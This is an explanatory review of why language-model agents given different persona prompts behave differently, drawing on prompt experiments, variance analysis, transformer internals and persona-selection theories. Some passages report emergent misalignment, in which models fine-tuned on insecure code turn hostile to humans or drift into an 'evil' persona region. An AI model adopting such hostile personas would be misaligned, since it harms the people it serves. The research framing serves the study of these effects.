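# Why language-model agents given different personas behave differently: evidence from prompts, circuits and steering

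## Persona prompts, agents and the parts of a language model

A persona prompt is text, usually at the start of a language model's input, that assigns the model a character, a trait or a demographic identity. Developers use these prompts to make agents built on the same model behave differently, and social scientists use them to simulate people with different backgrounds. An agent here is a language model that chooses actions over one or more steps, in a game, a simulation or a task with tools.

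In the simplest case, two personas differ by one word. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, divide a sum of money with an anonymous stranger. They used two prompts that were identical except that one began "You are a generous decision maker" and the other "You are a selfish decision maker". The generous agent gave away 49.1% on average and the selfish one 22.1%. Both ran on the same weights (the numbers that training fixes), so the adjective must account for the gap. It is harder to explain how, because something inside the model must connect a word near the start of the text to the amount at the end.

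Most persona prompts are longer. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) combined a personality description of about 80 words with a short reminder for the current stage of a text game and instructions for the task. At each turn, the agents chose from a menu of four kinds of action: read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move elsewhere. The share of an agent's actions that are reading is then a measure of how well it fits a persona such as "methodical and thorough".

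Behavioural heterogeneity means differences in how agents act, whatever the cause. Agent-based simulations depend on it, because researchers use them to study a market or a society by running many individual agents and watching what emerges. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) lists heterogeneous agents among the requirements for simulating a whole community. But two agents with different personas may act differently for reasons that have little to do with persona.

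### Where differences between agents come from

Persona content is the trait or identity itself. Researchers isolate it with a minimal pair, two prompts identical except for one word or phrase, as in the generous and selfish case. This method isolates the change in wording better than it isolates the trait, because in a game whose only move is to keep or give money, "selfish" comes close to an instruction to keep it. A trait word less directly related to the available actions might have much less effect.

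A prompt can express the same persona in different wordings. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the prompts in 47 earlier papers and found three formats for the role (direct assignment, a description in the third person, a mock interview) and three for the identity (a name such as Ms. Garcia, a plain phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", survey-style labels for race and gender). Combining them gives nine ways to set up the same person. Across five open models, the interview format and the names produced less stereotyped self-descriptions, and survey answers closer to those of the real group. A researcher who tests only one of the nine cannot tell whether an effect comes from the identity or the wording.

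Rewording a prompt can change an agent's behavior substantially, even without a persona. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested paraphrases of prompts that left agents free to choose what to do. In an education scenario, a Qwen agent stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original wording, 0% under one paraphrase and 100% under another. These percentages are rough because each wording had ten runs, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 0% and 100%.

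The task includes the rules, the goal and the story around them. Wang and colleagues kept the rules fixed and changed the story, using a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft in a mansion. On all three models they tested, agents talked most in the disease story, read most in the computer story and ran the most tests in the mansion story. Smaller features of the task text matter too. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 41 personas under 48 combinations of persona format, question format and temperature (a setting for randomness). Question format affected the results more than temperature did, and the most accurate persona changed with the settings. They measured the accuracy of exam-style answers on fairly small models, so extending the results to agents' actions is an assumption.

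The same persona can also behave differently on another model. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) built a simulated social network with personas copied from Moltbook, a platform on which AI agents post, and rotated the personas across base models. A persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 on Magistral-Small. Comments received are other agents' reactions, so they measure the agent's own choices only indirectly.

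Random sampling also makes answers differ. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) sent ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle to twelve models, a hundred times each. Differences between repeats of the same prompt on the same model accounted for 10.6% of the variation in the ideas' originality and 33.7% of the variation in their number. With only one answer per prompt, researchers cannot distinguish this random variation from an effect of the prompt.

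Separating these sources of variation requires repeated measurements across each one. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) is an unusually thorough example. Two language models rewrote every consumer complaint in 36 styles typical of writers who differ in age, place, education and social status, and three AI systems decided what remedy the complaints deserved. Priest also re-scored identical texts and tried all six orders of the answer options. For one system, style effects that were consistent across both rewriting models accounted for an estimated 1.6% of the variation in results for the same complaint. Most of the rest came from the choice of rewriting model, the particular paraphrase, the option order and noise. The personas are those of the people complaining, so the 1.6% doesn't estimate the effect of a persona that an agent adopts, but the same controls apply directly to agent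 personas. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a similar design for survey answers, with ten random seeds to measure sampling noise, thirty prompt variants to measure the effect of wording, and the spread of average answers to measure differences between models.

### Probabilities and random draws

Sampling differs from the other sources in one respect: it enters after the network has finished computing. A language model takes in a text and returns a score, called a logit, for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). One such computation is a forward pass. A separate step turns the logits z into probabilities and draws one token at random:

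p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature. Suppose that "keep" has a logit one unit above "give" and that all other tokens have negligible probability. The agent keeps the money in 73% of runs at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5, and the share approaches 100% as T approaches 0. Haase and colleagues point out that real systems still vary slightly at a temperature of zero because of parallel arithmetic on graphics processors.

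So a persona prompt can only change probabilities within one forward pass. A complete account of the pass would explain why keeping the money has a probability of 73%, but not why the agent gave it away on this occasion, because a random draw outside the network settled that. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the ten most probable next tokens, keeping those that are valid amounts, rescaling their probabilities to sum to one and computing the weighted mean. Their 22.1% for the selfish agent is therefore built from expected values, and no single run needs to produce it.

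Longer tasks make this more complicated because each action an agent samples becomes part of the input to its next forward pass. Two runs of the same agent with the same persona can start from the same probabilities, sample different first actions and have different inputs from then on. Random variation at the first step thus becomes a real difference in context at the second, and a mechanism found at the second step explains the agent's behaviour only given its first action.

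### Variance share

To compare the sources, researchers ask what fraction of the total variation in a behaviour goes with each one. This is the variance share, written η² (eta squared) in an analysis of variance. Take two personas and two tasks, and let the figures be the average share of an agent's actions that are "talk":

| | Task A | Task B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
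| Persona 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between the four cells and the overall mean of 0.35, or 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.15² + 0.25² = 0.17. The task means are 0.20 above and below the overall mean, so task contributes 4 × 0.20² = 0.16. The persona means are 0.05 above and below it, so persona contributes 4 × 0.05² = 0.01. Task therefore accounts for 0.16/0.17, or 94%, of the variation between the cells, and persona accounts for the other 6%.

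Persona can matter more than the 6% suggests. Persona 1 talks more than persona 2 in both tasks, and twice as much in task B. The percentage is small partly because variance is based on squared differences. The task effect is four times the persona effect in the original units, but sixteen times in variance.

The persona share can be zero even when the personas behave differently. If we swap the two figures for task B, persona 1 talks 0.10 of the time there and persona 2 talks 0.20. Both personas now average 0.35, so the persona share is zero, but the gap between them within each task is unchanged. The 6% has moved to the interaction, the part of the variation that depends on the combination of persona and task. Anyone who looks only at the overall persona share will miss personas whose effect changes direction between tasks.

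The table also leaves out noise because it holds averages. If single runs vary around their cell's average with a standard deviation of 0.20, the variance is 0.04 from task, 0.0025 from persona and 0.04 from sampling, or roughly 48.5%, 3% and 48.5% of the total. Averaging over repeated runs before the analysis, as Wang and colleagues did with three per condition, reduces the sampling share and raises the others. With one run per condition, the noise is included in the other parts, where it can be mistaken for an effect of persona or wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits benchmark scores into variation from the question, the prompt wording and the individual run, and treats its figure for wording as an upper bound.

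The results depend at least as much on what each study varied. In *Stable Personas* (2026), persona accounted for 92.3% of the variation in self-reports, the model for 0.3% and the prompt wording for 0.5%. Roytburg and Ippolito found that persona accounted for 8.6% of the variation in comments per post when two base models shared the network and 5.6% when four did, while the base model's share rose from 10.2% to 31.7%. On held-out data, the persona figure for four models was below zero, meaning that predicting from persona was less accurate than guessing the average.

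These numbers differ widely but don't conflict. *Stable Personas* set the strength of one trait, symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), to high, moderate or low and then scored the model on a questionnaire about the same trait, which comes close to asking the model to repeat its prompt. Roytburg and Ippolito measured a behaviour that depends heavily on what other agents do. A variance share describes one behaviour over one range of personas, tasks and models, and it generalises poorly beyond them.

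### The parts of a language model

Looking inside the network requires knowing only a few of its parts. *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2025) explains them using Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that divided the money. A tokenizer first splits the text into a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 128,256. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers. The vectors pass through 32 layers, and the model uses the final position's vector from the last layer to compute one logit for each token in the vocabulary.

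Between input and output, each layer adds something to the vector at every position and leaves the earlier contents in the sum. This running total is the residual stream. Writing r for the vector at one position, a layer does the following:

r → r + attention output → r + attention output + MLP output

The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the internals of these networks, describes both kinds of component as reading from the residual stream and adding their output back to it. A vector added at layer 10 is therefore still present at layer 30 unless a component in between cancels it.

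Attention in each layer consists of many heads working in parallel. Each head compares the current position with itself and the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mix of their information to the current position. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at one position, without access to the others, and adds the result to that vector. Ma locates much of a model's stored knowledge in the MLPs.

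"Selfish" is near the start of the prompt, the model produces the amount at the end, and only attention moves information between positions. Any influence the adjective has on the amount must therefore pass through at least one attention head, perhaps in several steps through the words in between, with MLPs transforming it along the way.

Activations are the numbers that a model computes while it processes a given text. The weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, so a persona's effect on a forward pass must appear in the activations. For example, the residual stream at the last token after layer 20 is an activation vector of 4,096 numbers. Subtracting the vector for the selfish prompt from the vector for the generous prompt gives a direction from the selfish state to the generous one. A dot product with that direction measures how far any other activation lies along it. The subtraction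 does not establish whether the direction represents generosity in general or only the difference between these two prompts.

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another to see how far the output follows. Steering adds a direction to the residual stream during a run in order to change the behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

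h ≈ f(1)d(1) + f(2)d(2) + …

Here h is the activation, each d is a direction from the dictionary, called a feature, and nearly all the strengths f are zero for any one text. Researchers usually label a feature by the texts on which it is active, so a label like "fairness" is an interpretation of those texts and can be wrong. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. For the money game, it might consist of the heads that move information about "selfish" to the last position and the MLPs that use it to raise the logits for small amounts.

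### Three levels of explanation

Experiments on prompts explain an agent's behavior in terms of the prompt's wording. For example, the selfish agent gave less because its prompt contained the word "selfish", and replacing that word with "generous" raises the amount. These experiments need only inputs and outputs, so they work on commercial models whose weights are private.

Researchers can explain the difference in behavior at the level of components by identifying the layers, heads or features that carry persona information to the output. This requires access to activations, which in practice limits most such work to open-weight models like Llama. They can also explain it at the level of interventions by finding a change inside the model that changes the agent's action. For example, adding a particular direction to the activations makes the agent give more, while subtracting it makes the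 agent give less.

An answer at one level does not guarantee an answer at another. Researchers can know that a word in the prompt matters without knowing its route through the network. Activations can also differ between a male and a female persona when the amount of money given does not, which means that the model represents the difference but does not use it in the decision. Steering can change the amount along many directions if the push is large enough, including directions that the word "selfish" does not affect, so its success is weak evidence about how the prompt itself works. A stricter test would block the proposed route while keeping the adjective in the prompt, then check that giving returns to its level without a persona and that the model's other behaviour stays intact.

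## Theories of what a persona prompt changes

Putting the word "selfish" in a persona prompt changes a model's activations, which in turn change how much money the agent gives away. Theories differ on how this happens. According to most of them, the prompt changes the model's estimate of who is speaking, and the action follows from that estimate. A simpler theory is that the persona words directly raise the probability of matching actions, without the model inferring a character. Both explain why the selfish agent gives less, but they differ on whether the word should also affect choices unrelated to money.

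### The prompt as evidence about the speaker

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in text by many writers. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that this task pushes a model to estimate what the writer of a passage believes and wants. He claimed that models sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the text the models generate.

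Andreas illustrated both with an imaginary encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, whose type is never stated. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small recurrent network on them. Of the articles the network wrote, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted type B and 36% fitted only type O, close to the equal shares in the training data. A linear classifier identified the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he set the starting state to the average for type A articles, the network wrote type A text 89% of the time.

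Author type is almost the only thing worth learning in this encyclopedia, so the result shows what is possible but not what large models do. For large models, Andreas cites a test with questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. The share of truthful answers was about 38% under a standard prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions. But the Professor Smith prompt also described a wish to answer truthfully, which a model could follow as an instruction without representing a professor.

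*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a similar process as role-play, in which the model continues the text as the character in the prompt would. The paper also draws on the pseudonymous writer Janus's idea that the model is a simulator, which maintains a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far and never commits to one. In the paper's example, the model "thinks of" an object for a game of twenty questions. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model sometimes names a different object that fits all its earlier replies equally well.

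A persona's unstated traits work in the same way. "Selfish" leaves open whether the character is patient or polite, and the model can fill in these traits differently on separate runs. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) point out that two runs from the same short list of traits may therefore contradict each other without any error by the model. They recommend long life stories as prompts because these leave fewer traits open.

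Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether characters exist as representations inside the model. Andreas's claims require such representations, at least some of the time. Measurements of activations can therefore count against Andreas's account, but Shanahan and colleagues' role-play view would still be usable as a description of behaviour.

### A worked example

Kang and colleagues write the prediction as a mixture over possible states of the speaker. With a finite list of characters z, a context c and an action a, it becomes:

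p(a | c) = Σ p(z | c) × p(a | z, c)

The probability of an action is the average of each character's probability of taking it, weighted by the probability the model assigns to that character. Suppose only two characters are possible in an investigation game, one sociable and one studious, and the prompt adds "You enjoy other people's company." In this example, with invented numbers, that sentence would appear in 60% of descriptions of the sociable character and 10% of those of the studious one.

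| | Talks | Runs a test | Weight before the prompt | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable character | 70% of turns | 10% of turns | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Studious character | 20% of turns | 30% of turns | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Bayes' rule multiplies each old weight by the probability of the sentence, giving 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, then divides both by their sum to get new weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The probability of talking rises from 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 30% to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50%. The probability of running a test falls from 26% to 18%, although the prompt doesn't mention tests. Assuming that the prompt affects behavior through a character adds this side effect to the prediction.

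The agent's own actions also become evidence. If it talks on the first turn, the weight on the sociable character rises to 0.84 and the probability of talking on the second turn is 62%. If it does something else, the weight falls to 0.36 and the probability is 38%. Two agents with identical prompts can therefore end up acting as different characters after one random draw. A simple tendency to repeat recent actions would produce much the same pattern, so this divergence alone wouldn't establish that the model represents characters.

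A good fit to the formula wouldn't show that either. *R2A* (2026) applies the same decomposition to agents' actions. It calls the formula's weights "persona selection" and each character's behaviour "persona realization", and notes that a model needn't implement the two as separate modules.

### The Assistant as the default character

Most agents run on models that have also gone through post-training, in which developers adjust the weights so that the model answers as a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, proposes that a model learns to play many characters in pretraining and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, people who use a chatbot are mostly interacting with that character.

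In the worked example, post-training gives one character a higher starting weight. If the studious character is the Assistant and starts at 0.98 instead of 0.8, the same sentence about company raises the chance of talking only from 21% to 25%. Under this model, a mild persona prompt should make agents differ less after post-training than before, and moving an agent far from the Assistant should take stronger evidence.

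The main evidence comes from training rather than prompting. Marks and colleagues discuss emergent misalignment, in which developers fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrow set of examples) to write insecure code, and it then expresses hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. When the requests in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, training on the same code no longer has this effect. They explain the difference by treating unrequested security holes as evidence of a malicious author, and requested ones as evidence only of someone following instructions. Learned associations could also explain why explicit requests remove the effect, since the model may have linked insecure code to the request. They less easily explain the original hostility, because the training examples contain nothing about harming people.

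Some evidence also suggests that post-training reuses what pretraining built. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could identify emotions from the activations of base models (models with pretraining only) as well as from those of their post-trained versions. This supports the idea of a repertoire but doesn't show how a prompt selects from it.

Results on role-playing agents fit the view that the Assistant is a strong default, with some reservations. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters in simulated stories, with and without a persona description. The characters' choices differed between the two versions at about one decision point in four. At those points, the persona determined the action 54% to 68% of the time under five of the models and 36% under Gemini. The analysis excluded characters that failed a check for the persona's presence, so the influence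 across all characters may be smaller. Agreement at the other points is not necessarily due to the Assistant, because a story often leaves any sensible character with one obvious move. Without a description, the models initially inferred the character from the story world and earlier scenes, as the evidence view predicts.

Kang and colleagues are more pessimistic about post-training. They argue that it makes the personality part of z largely independent of the context and makes the model more sensitive to words that it interprets as instructions. In their tests on seven pairs of models, base models assigned human dialogue about the same probability as their own output, while post-trained models assigned it a much lower probability. This is good evidence of a narrower range of speakers, but weaker evidence about persona prompts, because the post-trained models received only an instruction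 to continue as the user, not a persona.

The Assistant's preferences can also affect text the model writes in another voice. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between a harmless task and a request for help poisoning a water supply. The model continued the message with the harmless result 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Over many variants, its base model stayed near even odds. Agents with different personas may therefore share preferences that come from the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains, and they discuss the possibility that separate machinery selects between characters in a way that none of the characters' own motives explain.

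### Directions, spaces and regions

These theories do not specify what a character would look like in the activations. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a paper on which part of a language model might count as a mind, sets out three hypotheses.

**Gateway features** are single directions in activation space that shape behaviour across most, if not all, contexts. Beckmann and Butlin cite a model that was trained to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files and afterwards named Hitler as a dinner guest. They argue that training on one command could hardly have created all of the model's hostile answers, so those answers must have existed already, and a shift along one direction made them accessible. If a persona prompt moves the model along such a direction, agents with different personas should differ in related ways across many tasks.

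**Persona space.** Several directions together specify an agent's general disposition. The number appears to be small. In one model, a handful captured most of the variation between 275 prompted roles, though other models needed more. Personas with very different descriptions could then occupy nearby positions and act alike, and a simulation with a thousand persona prompts might contain far fewer independent ways of behaving.

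**Persona regions.** The space contains stable regions that the model tends to return to, and each corresponds to a coherent character. Small changes to a prompt would have little effect within a region, but a change that crossed a boundary would alter many behaviours together. Beckmann and Butlin think the evidence is strongest for the region around the Assistant. They also point to an "evil" region, which models reach after fine-tuning on material as different as bad medical advice and extreme sports.

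Most of the evidence for regions comes from fine-tuning and long conversations, and a line at the top of a prompt may be too weak to move a model between them. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from roles, which are shallower. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model that training or context has pushed deeper into the character does not. If this distinction applies, agents with different persona prompts could all be the Assistant in different roles. They would differ in style and everyday choices but refuse the same requests.

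A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests how a character can persist once it is active. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation that had led it to describe itself as conscious. They then edited the data that attention had stored for the model's earlier turns, shifting it towards the Assistant without changing any words. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times without the edit and a "language model" all ten times with it. The answer therefore depended on internal state carried forward from earlier turns, not just on the words. Beckmann and Butlin call the result preliminary, and it covers one model in one conversation.

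### Words bound directly to actions

The deflationary account is simpler. In the money game, a circuit that raises the logits for small amounts when the prompt contains "selfish" would be enough. The model would not have to represent a selfish person with other opinions and habits. The circuit could respond to the word's meaning instead of its spelling, so "greedy" could work as well as "selfish". Post-training makes such circuits more plausible because it rewards models for behaving as the prompt describes.

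Wang and colleagues found some support for this in their text games, where rewriting a sociable persona without its concrete words for talking removed 95% of its consistency across stories. But simple word matching is not enough to explain their results, because the number of action words in a description did not reliably predict how well a persona carried over, and a persona with none ranked second of ten for consistency.

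A more flexible version of this theory would connect each trait word to many actions, so that "selfish" reduces gifts, shortens apologies and encourages haggling through separate links. With enough links, the agent would behave exactly as if the model represented a selfish character, and no experiment on prompts alone could distinguish the two explanations. The difference would be inside the model, where the links would pass through a shared state if the model represented a character.

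### Observations that separate the accounts

| Observation | If a character lies in between | If words bind directly to actions |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer across tasks | The persona affects new tasks, including actions that the prompt does not suggest | The persona has an effect only where an available action matches its words |
| Stability under paraphrase | Descriptions of the same person produce similar behaviour | The effect weakens when a rewrite removes the words closest to the actions |
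| Shared internal direction | Different descriptions of a trait move activations the same way, and blocking that direction weakens many behaviours | Blocking one link leaves the others intact |

Transfer between tasks is hard to measure because the same trait can lead to different actions. A thorough person might read manuals when repairing a computer and run tests when investigating a theft, so a change in action frequencies doesn't rule out a stable character. A fairer measure would be something that thoroughness should affect in both tasks, such as how much evidence the agent collects before deciding.

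Paraphrases have the opposite problem, because they can change the character along with the words. Wang and colleagues replaced "conversation and discussion" with phrases such as "dialogic sense-making", which suggest an academic at least as much as a sociable person. A better test would use several natural rewrites and have human readers check that they describe the same person.

A shared direction is the most informative of the three observations, but it could represent the idea of selfishness rather than the agent's own character, since a model also needs that idea to understand a selfish opponent. In another small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin held Qwen near the Assistant persona while it wrote its replies and found that its activations during the user's turns hardly changed. They suggest that the model uses the same direction during those turns to represent the user. Researchers therefore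 need to measure a persona direction at the positions where the agent chooses its action and check that it responds to the agent's own persona rather than someone else's.

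## Experiments that vary the persona, the task story and the wording

These theories make predictions about whether a persona's effect carries over to a new task and whether it survives rewording. Researchers can test both with prompts alone. A fair test of carry-over needs tasks with different stories but the same choices, because an agent that reads more in one task may only have more to read there. Wang and colleagues designed their three text games to meet this condition.

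### Three stories with the same choices

Each game has four stages, in which the agent classifies a problem, identifies it, traces it and resolves it. In the disease story, this means naming the type of disease, the disease itself, its source and a treatment. All three games have six locations and the same four kinds of action. An agent can use each document, character or test only once per stage. Between stages, the program clears the agent's context and keeps only its last answer, which stops early advantages from building up.

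The ten personas come from theories of learning styles. One trusts first impressions, another wants evidence from several sources, and another prefers doing to reading. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a personality would carry over from one story to another, so they avoided direct instructions such as "always read before talking", which an agent could follow in any story. They ran every persona three times in seven scenarios of each game on LLaMA-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

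The agents' average behaviour differed greatly between stories. The ranges below cover the three models, and the remaining actions were moves between locations.

| Share of actions | Disease outbreak | Computer fault | Mansion theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 21–27% | 52–63% | 36–46% |
| Talk | 29–39% | 6–8% | 14–21% |
| Test | 3–6% | 4–7% | 14–19% |

For these three actions, story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much of the variance as persona. The gap is smaller in the original units, where the averages for the three stories were spread about 2.2 to 5.6 times as widely as those for the ten personas. Persona accounted for more of the variation than story only for moving in LLaMA (25% versus 21%).

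The games aren't perfectly matched. The computer story has five characters to question and the others have seven, but that difference is too small to explain why agents talked roughly five times as much in the disease story. A bigger complication is that the agent is a school student in the disease story, a support engineer in the computer story and a detective in the mansion story. An assigned occupation is itself a kind of persona, so part of the story effect may be a persona effect.

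### Narrative priors

Wang and colleagues call these tendencies narrative priors, meaning habits of action that a story triggers even though the available decisions are the same. They attribute them to pretraining text, in which medical stories involve consultations, computer faults involve documentation and crimes involve forensic tests. To check this, they built a fourth game about a kitchen inspector and predicted that agents would talk more than the average for the first three. Talk made up 21.3% of GPT-4o agents' actions in the new game, against an average of 17.7%. This is modest support, because talk made up only 6% of actions in the computer story, which lowered the average.

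The habits might instead be sensible strategies. Reading logs, for example, is a good way to find a computer fault, and agents that read more in the computer story succeeded more often, with a correlation of about 0.34. Elsewhere the correlation between the favoured action and success was weaker or negative. For talking in the disease story, it was -0.29 on GPT-4o and 0.18 on LLaMA, and for testing in the mansion story, it ranged from -0.25 to 0.04 across models. The negative correlations don't prove that the habits cause failure, because an agent may keep asking questions when it is already stuck.

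Narrative priors also persisted when the prompt changed. When Wang and colleagues replaced the action verbs with codes such as ACTION_BETA, GPT-4o agents in the disease story talked even more, with talking rising from 31% to 52% of their actions. The verbs in the menu therefore can't be what causes the habit, although this test had only seven sessions per story. In another test, they told agents that at least 60% of their actions should be of one type (reading, talking or testing). That type became more common in eight of nine cases, but its share still varied by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories.

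Only the instruction to test in the mansion failed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the story had already pushed testing to its limit, but testing made up less than a fifth of actions there, which would be a strangely low limit. The game may not have offered enough tests.

### Recognising a persona in another story

Persona still matters a lot within one story. Its average share of the variance reached 0.64 in the computer story, and LLaMA's success rate in the disease story ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify the persona from 16 measures of behaviour, such as the share of talking and the number of sources used. When the training and test sessions came from the same story, the classifiers identified the correct persona out of ten 31.9% of the time. They recognised the sociable persona in 90.5% of its sessions in the computer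 story, where most agents hardly talked, but in only 42.9% in the disease story.

When the classifiers had to recognise personas in a story they had not trained on, accuracy fell to 10.4%, against 10% by chance. The personas may still have differed in similar ways across stories, because a shift in every agent's behaviour can hide those differences from a classifier. For example, a classifier trained on the computer story labelled 96.7% of sessions in the disease story as the sociable persona, probably because almost any agent in the disease story talked enough to look sociable by the standards of the computer story.

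The Behavioral Consistency Index removes this shift by comparing each persona with the average for its story. For every one of the 16 measures, it uses a standardised score:

z = (persona's average − story's average) / standard deviation across personas in that story

If personas in the computer story talk 6% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a persona that talks 12% of the time scores +2. In a disease story with an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points, it would need to talk 50% of the time to get the same score. Each persona has a profile of 16 such scores per story, and the index is the average correlation between its profiles over the three pairs of stories. A value near 1 means the persona differs from the others in the same way in all three stories.

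On GPT-4o, the sociable persona's correlations were -0.23 between the disease and computer stories, 0.13 between disease and mansion, and 0.76 between computer and mansion. Its index is the average of the three, 0.22. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the persona labels at random, 5% of the results were above 0.33, so 0.22 could easily be due to chance. The same persona scored 0.80 on LLaMA. Other personas varied even more between models, such as the confident one, which scored 0.73 on LLaMA and -0.15 on GPT-OSS.

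Accuracy across stories rose to 21.0% when the researchers kept only the five most consistent personas. They compare this with a chance rate of 10%, but chance would be 20% if the classifier had only five options. Random sets of five personas averaged 13.1%, which suggests that choosing consistent ones helps.

### Behavioural anchors

According to Wang and colleagues, personas carry over when they contain behavioural anchors, words that name an available action. For example, "conversation" refers to talking, which is one of the available actions, but "high-level thinking" matches none of them. The number of anchors accounted for 65% of the variation in the consistency index across 30 combinations of persona and model (R² = 0.65).

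This figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers counted anchors from the persona's behaviour rather than from its text. They counted a measure as an anchor if the persona's z-score was above 0.3 in all three stories or below −0.3 in all three. The consistency index uses the same z-scores, so a persona that deviates in the same direction in every story will tend to score well on both the anchor count and the index, whatever its wording.

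The rewriting experiment is better evidence because it changes the words themselves. Replacing the sociable persona's concrete words with abstract ones lowered its index on GPT-4o by 95%, from 0.22 to 0.01. The 95% interval for the drop ran from 0.04 to 0.38, and most of the drop came from one pair of stories, computer and mansion, where the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.22. The rewritten persona still talked more than average in every story, with z-scores between 0.12 and 0.34, compared with 0.31 to 0.88 for the original. The concrete words therefore seem to account for more than half of the persona's extra talking, but not all of it.

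Similarly rewriting a persona that tries to cover every source cut that persona's index by 57%, from 0.86 to 0.37. This result is harder to interpret because the same persona scored about zero on GPT-4o in the main experiment, and Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

A persona can also change an agent's decisions without naming the action to take. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a department of seven agents discussing 20 published cases of a spinal condition. They generated the case reports once, replayed them in each run, and varied only the prompts of the deputy and the chair, who makes the decision. Without a persona, the chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs. With personas written as rules of conduct, an autocratic chair did so in 93% of runs and an avoidant one in 2%.

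Bai and colleagues then described only the chairs' traits, without mentioning treatment, tests or how to run the meeting. The autocratic persona kept 57% of its effect and the avoidant persona 76%. Concrete instructions therefore strengthen a persona's effect but aren't necessary for it. The trait descriptions were still fairly closely related to the decision, since the autocratic one included a tendency to stop weighing evidence after forming a view. Some behaviour appeared only under explicit rules. With traits alone, the avoidant chair did not pass the decision to the patient's family, even though its description mentioned a wish to share responsibility with as many people as possible.

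These personas also made repeated runs more alike. All three runs agreed in 50% of cases without a persona and in 85% to 90% of cases with an autocratic or avoidant one. Most of this agreement is expected when a persona makes one choice much more likely. If a chair operates immediately in 93% of runs, three independent runs will all do so about 80% of the time. A strong persona can therefore make agents differ more from each other while making each one vary less between runs.

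### Selfish players in trust games

In economic games, persona can be the largest influence on behaviour. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games with a selfish persona, an unselfish persona or no persona. The sender has 12 points and can send 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them. The receiver gets triple that amount and decides how much to return.

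In a single round, ChatGPT-4 sent 23% of its points with a selfish persona and 73% with an unselfish one. Claude sent 20% and 87%, and Bard sent 49% and 66%. As receivers, the three models returned 0% to 17% with the selfish persona and 37% to 50% with the unselfish one. Overall, changing the persona affected play about 2 to 2.5 times as much as changing the model.

This does not conflict with the results from the investigation games, because the studies compare persona with different things. Ou and colleagues compared it with the model and never changed the story, while Wang and colleagues compared it with the story. The model made little difference in Wang's games too. Average reading differed by 6 to 11 percentage points between models within a story, but by 31 to 36 points between stories on the same model. In the simulated hospital, replacing the chair's model moved decisions by 3 to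 20 points, again less than the strongest personas did. The studies' ratios are also in different units, since a ratio of 2 to 2.5 in average play would be roughly 4 to 6 in variance.

The personas also differ in how directly they relate to the choice. As in the money game, "selfish" and "unselfish" nearly name the answers in a trust game, and are at opposite ends of the scale. All ten learning styles describe someone trying to solve the case, and half of them imply no single action. Selfishness might matter little in an investigation game, just as a preference for reading would matter little in a trust game. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither study used the other's personas.

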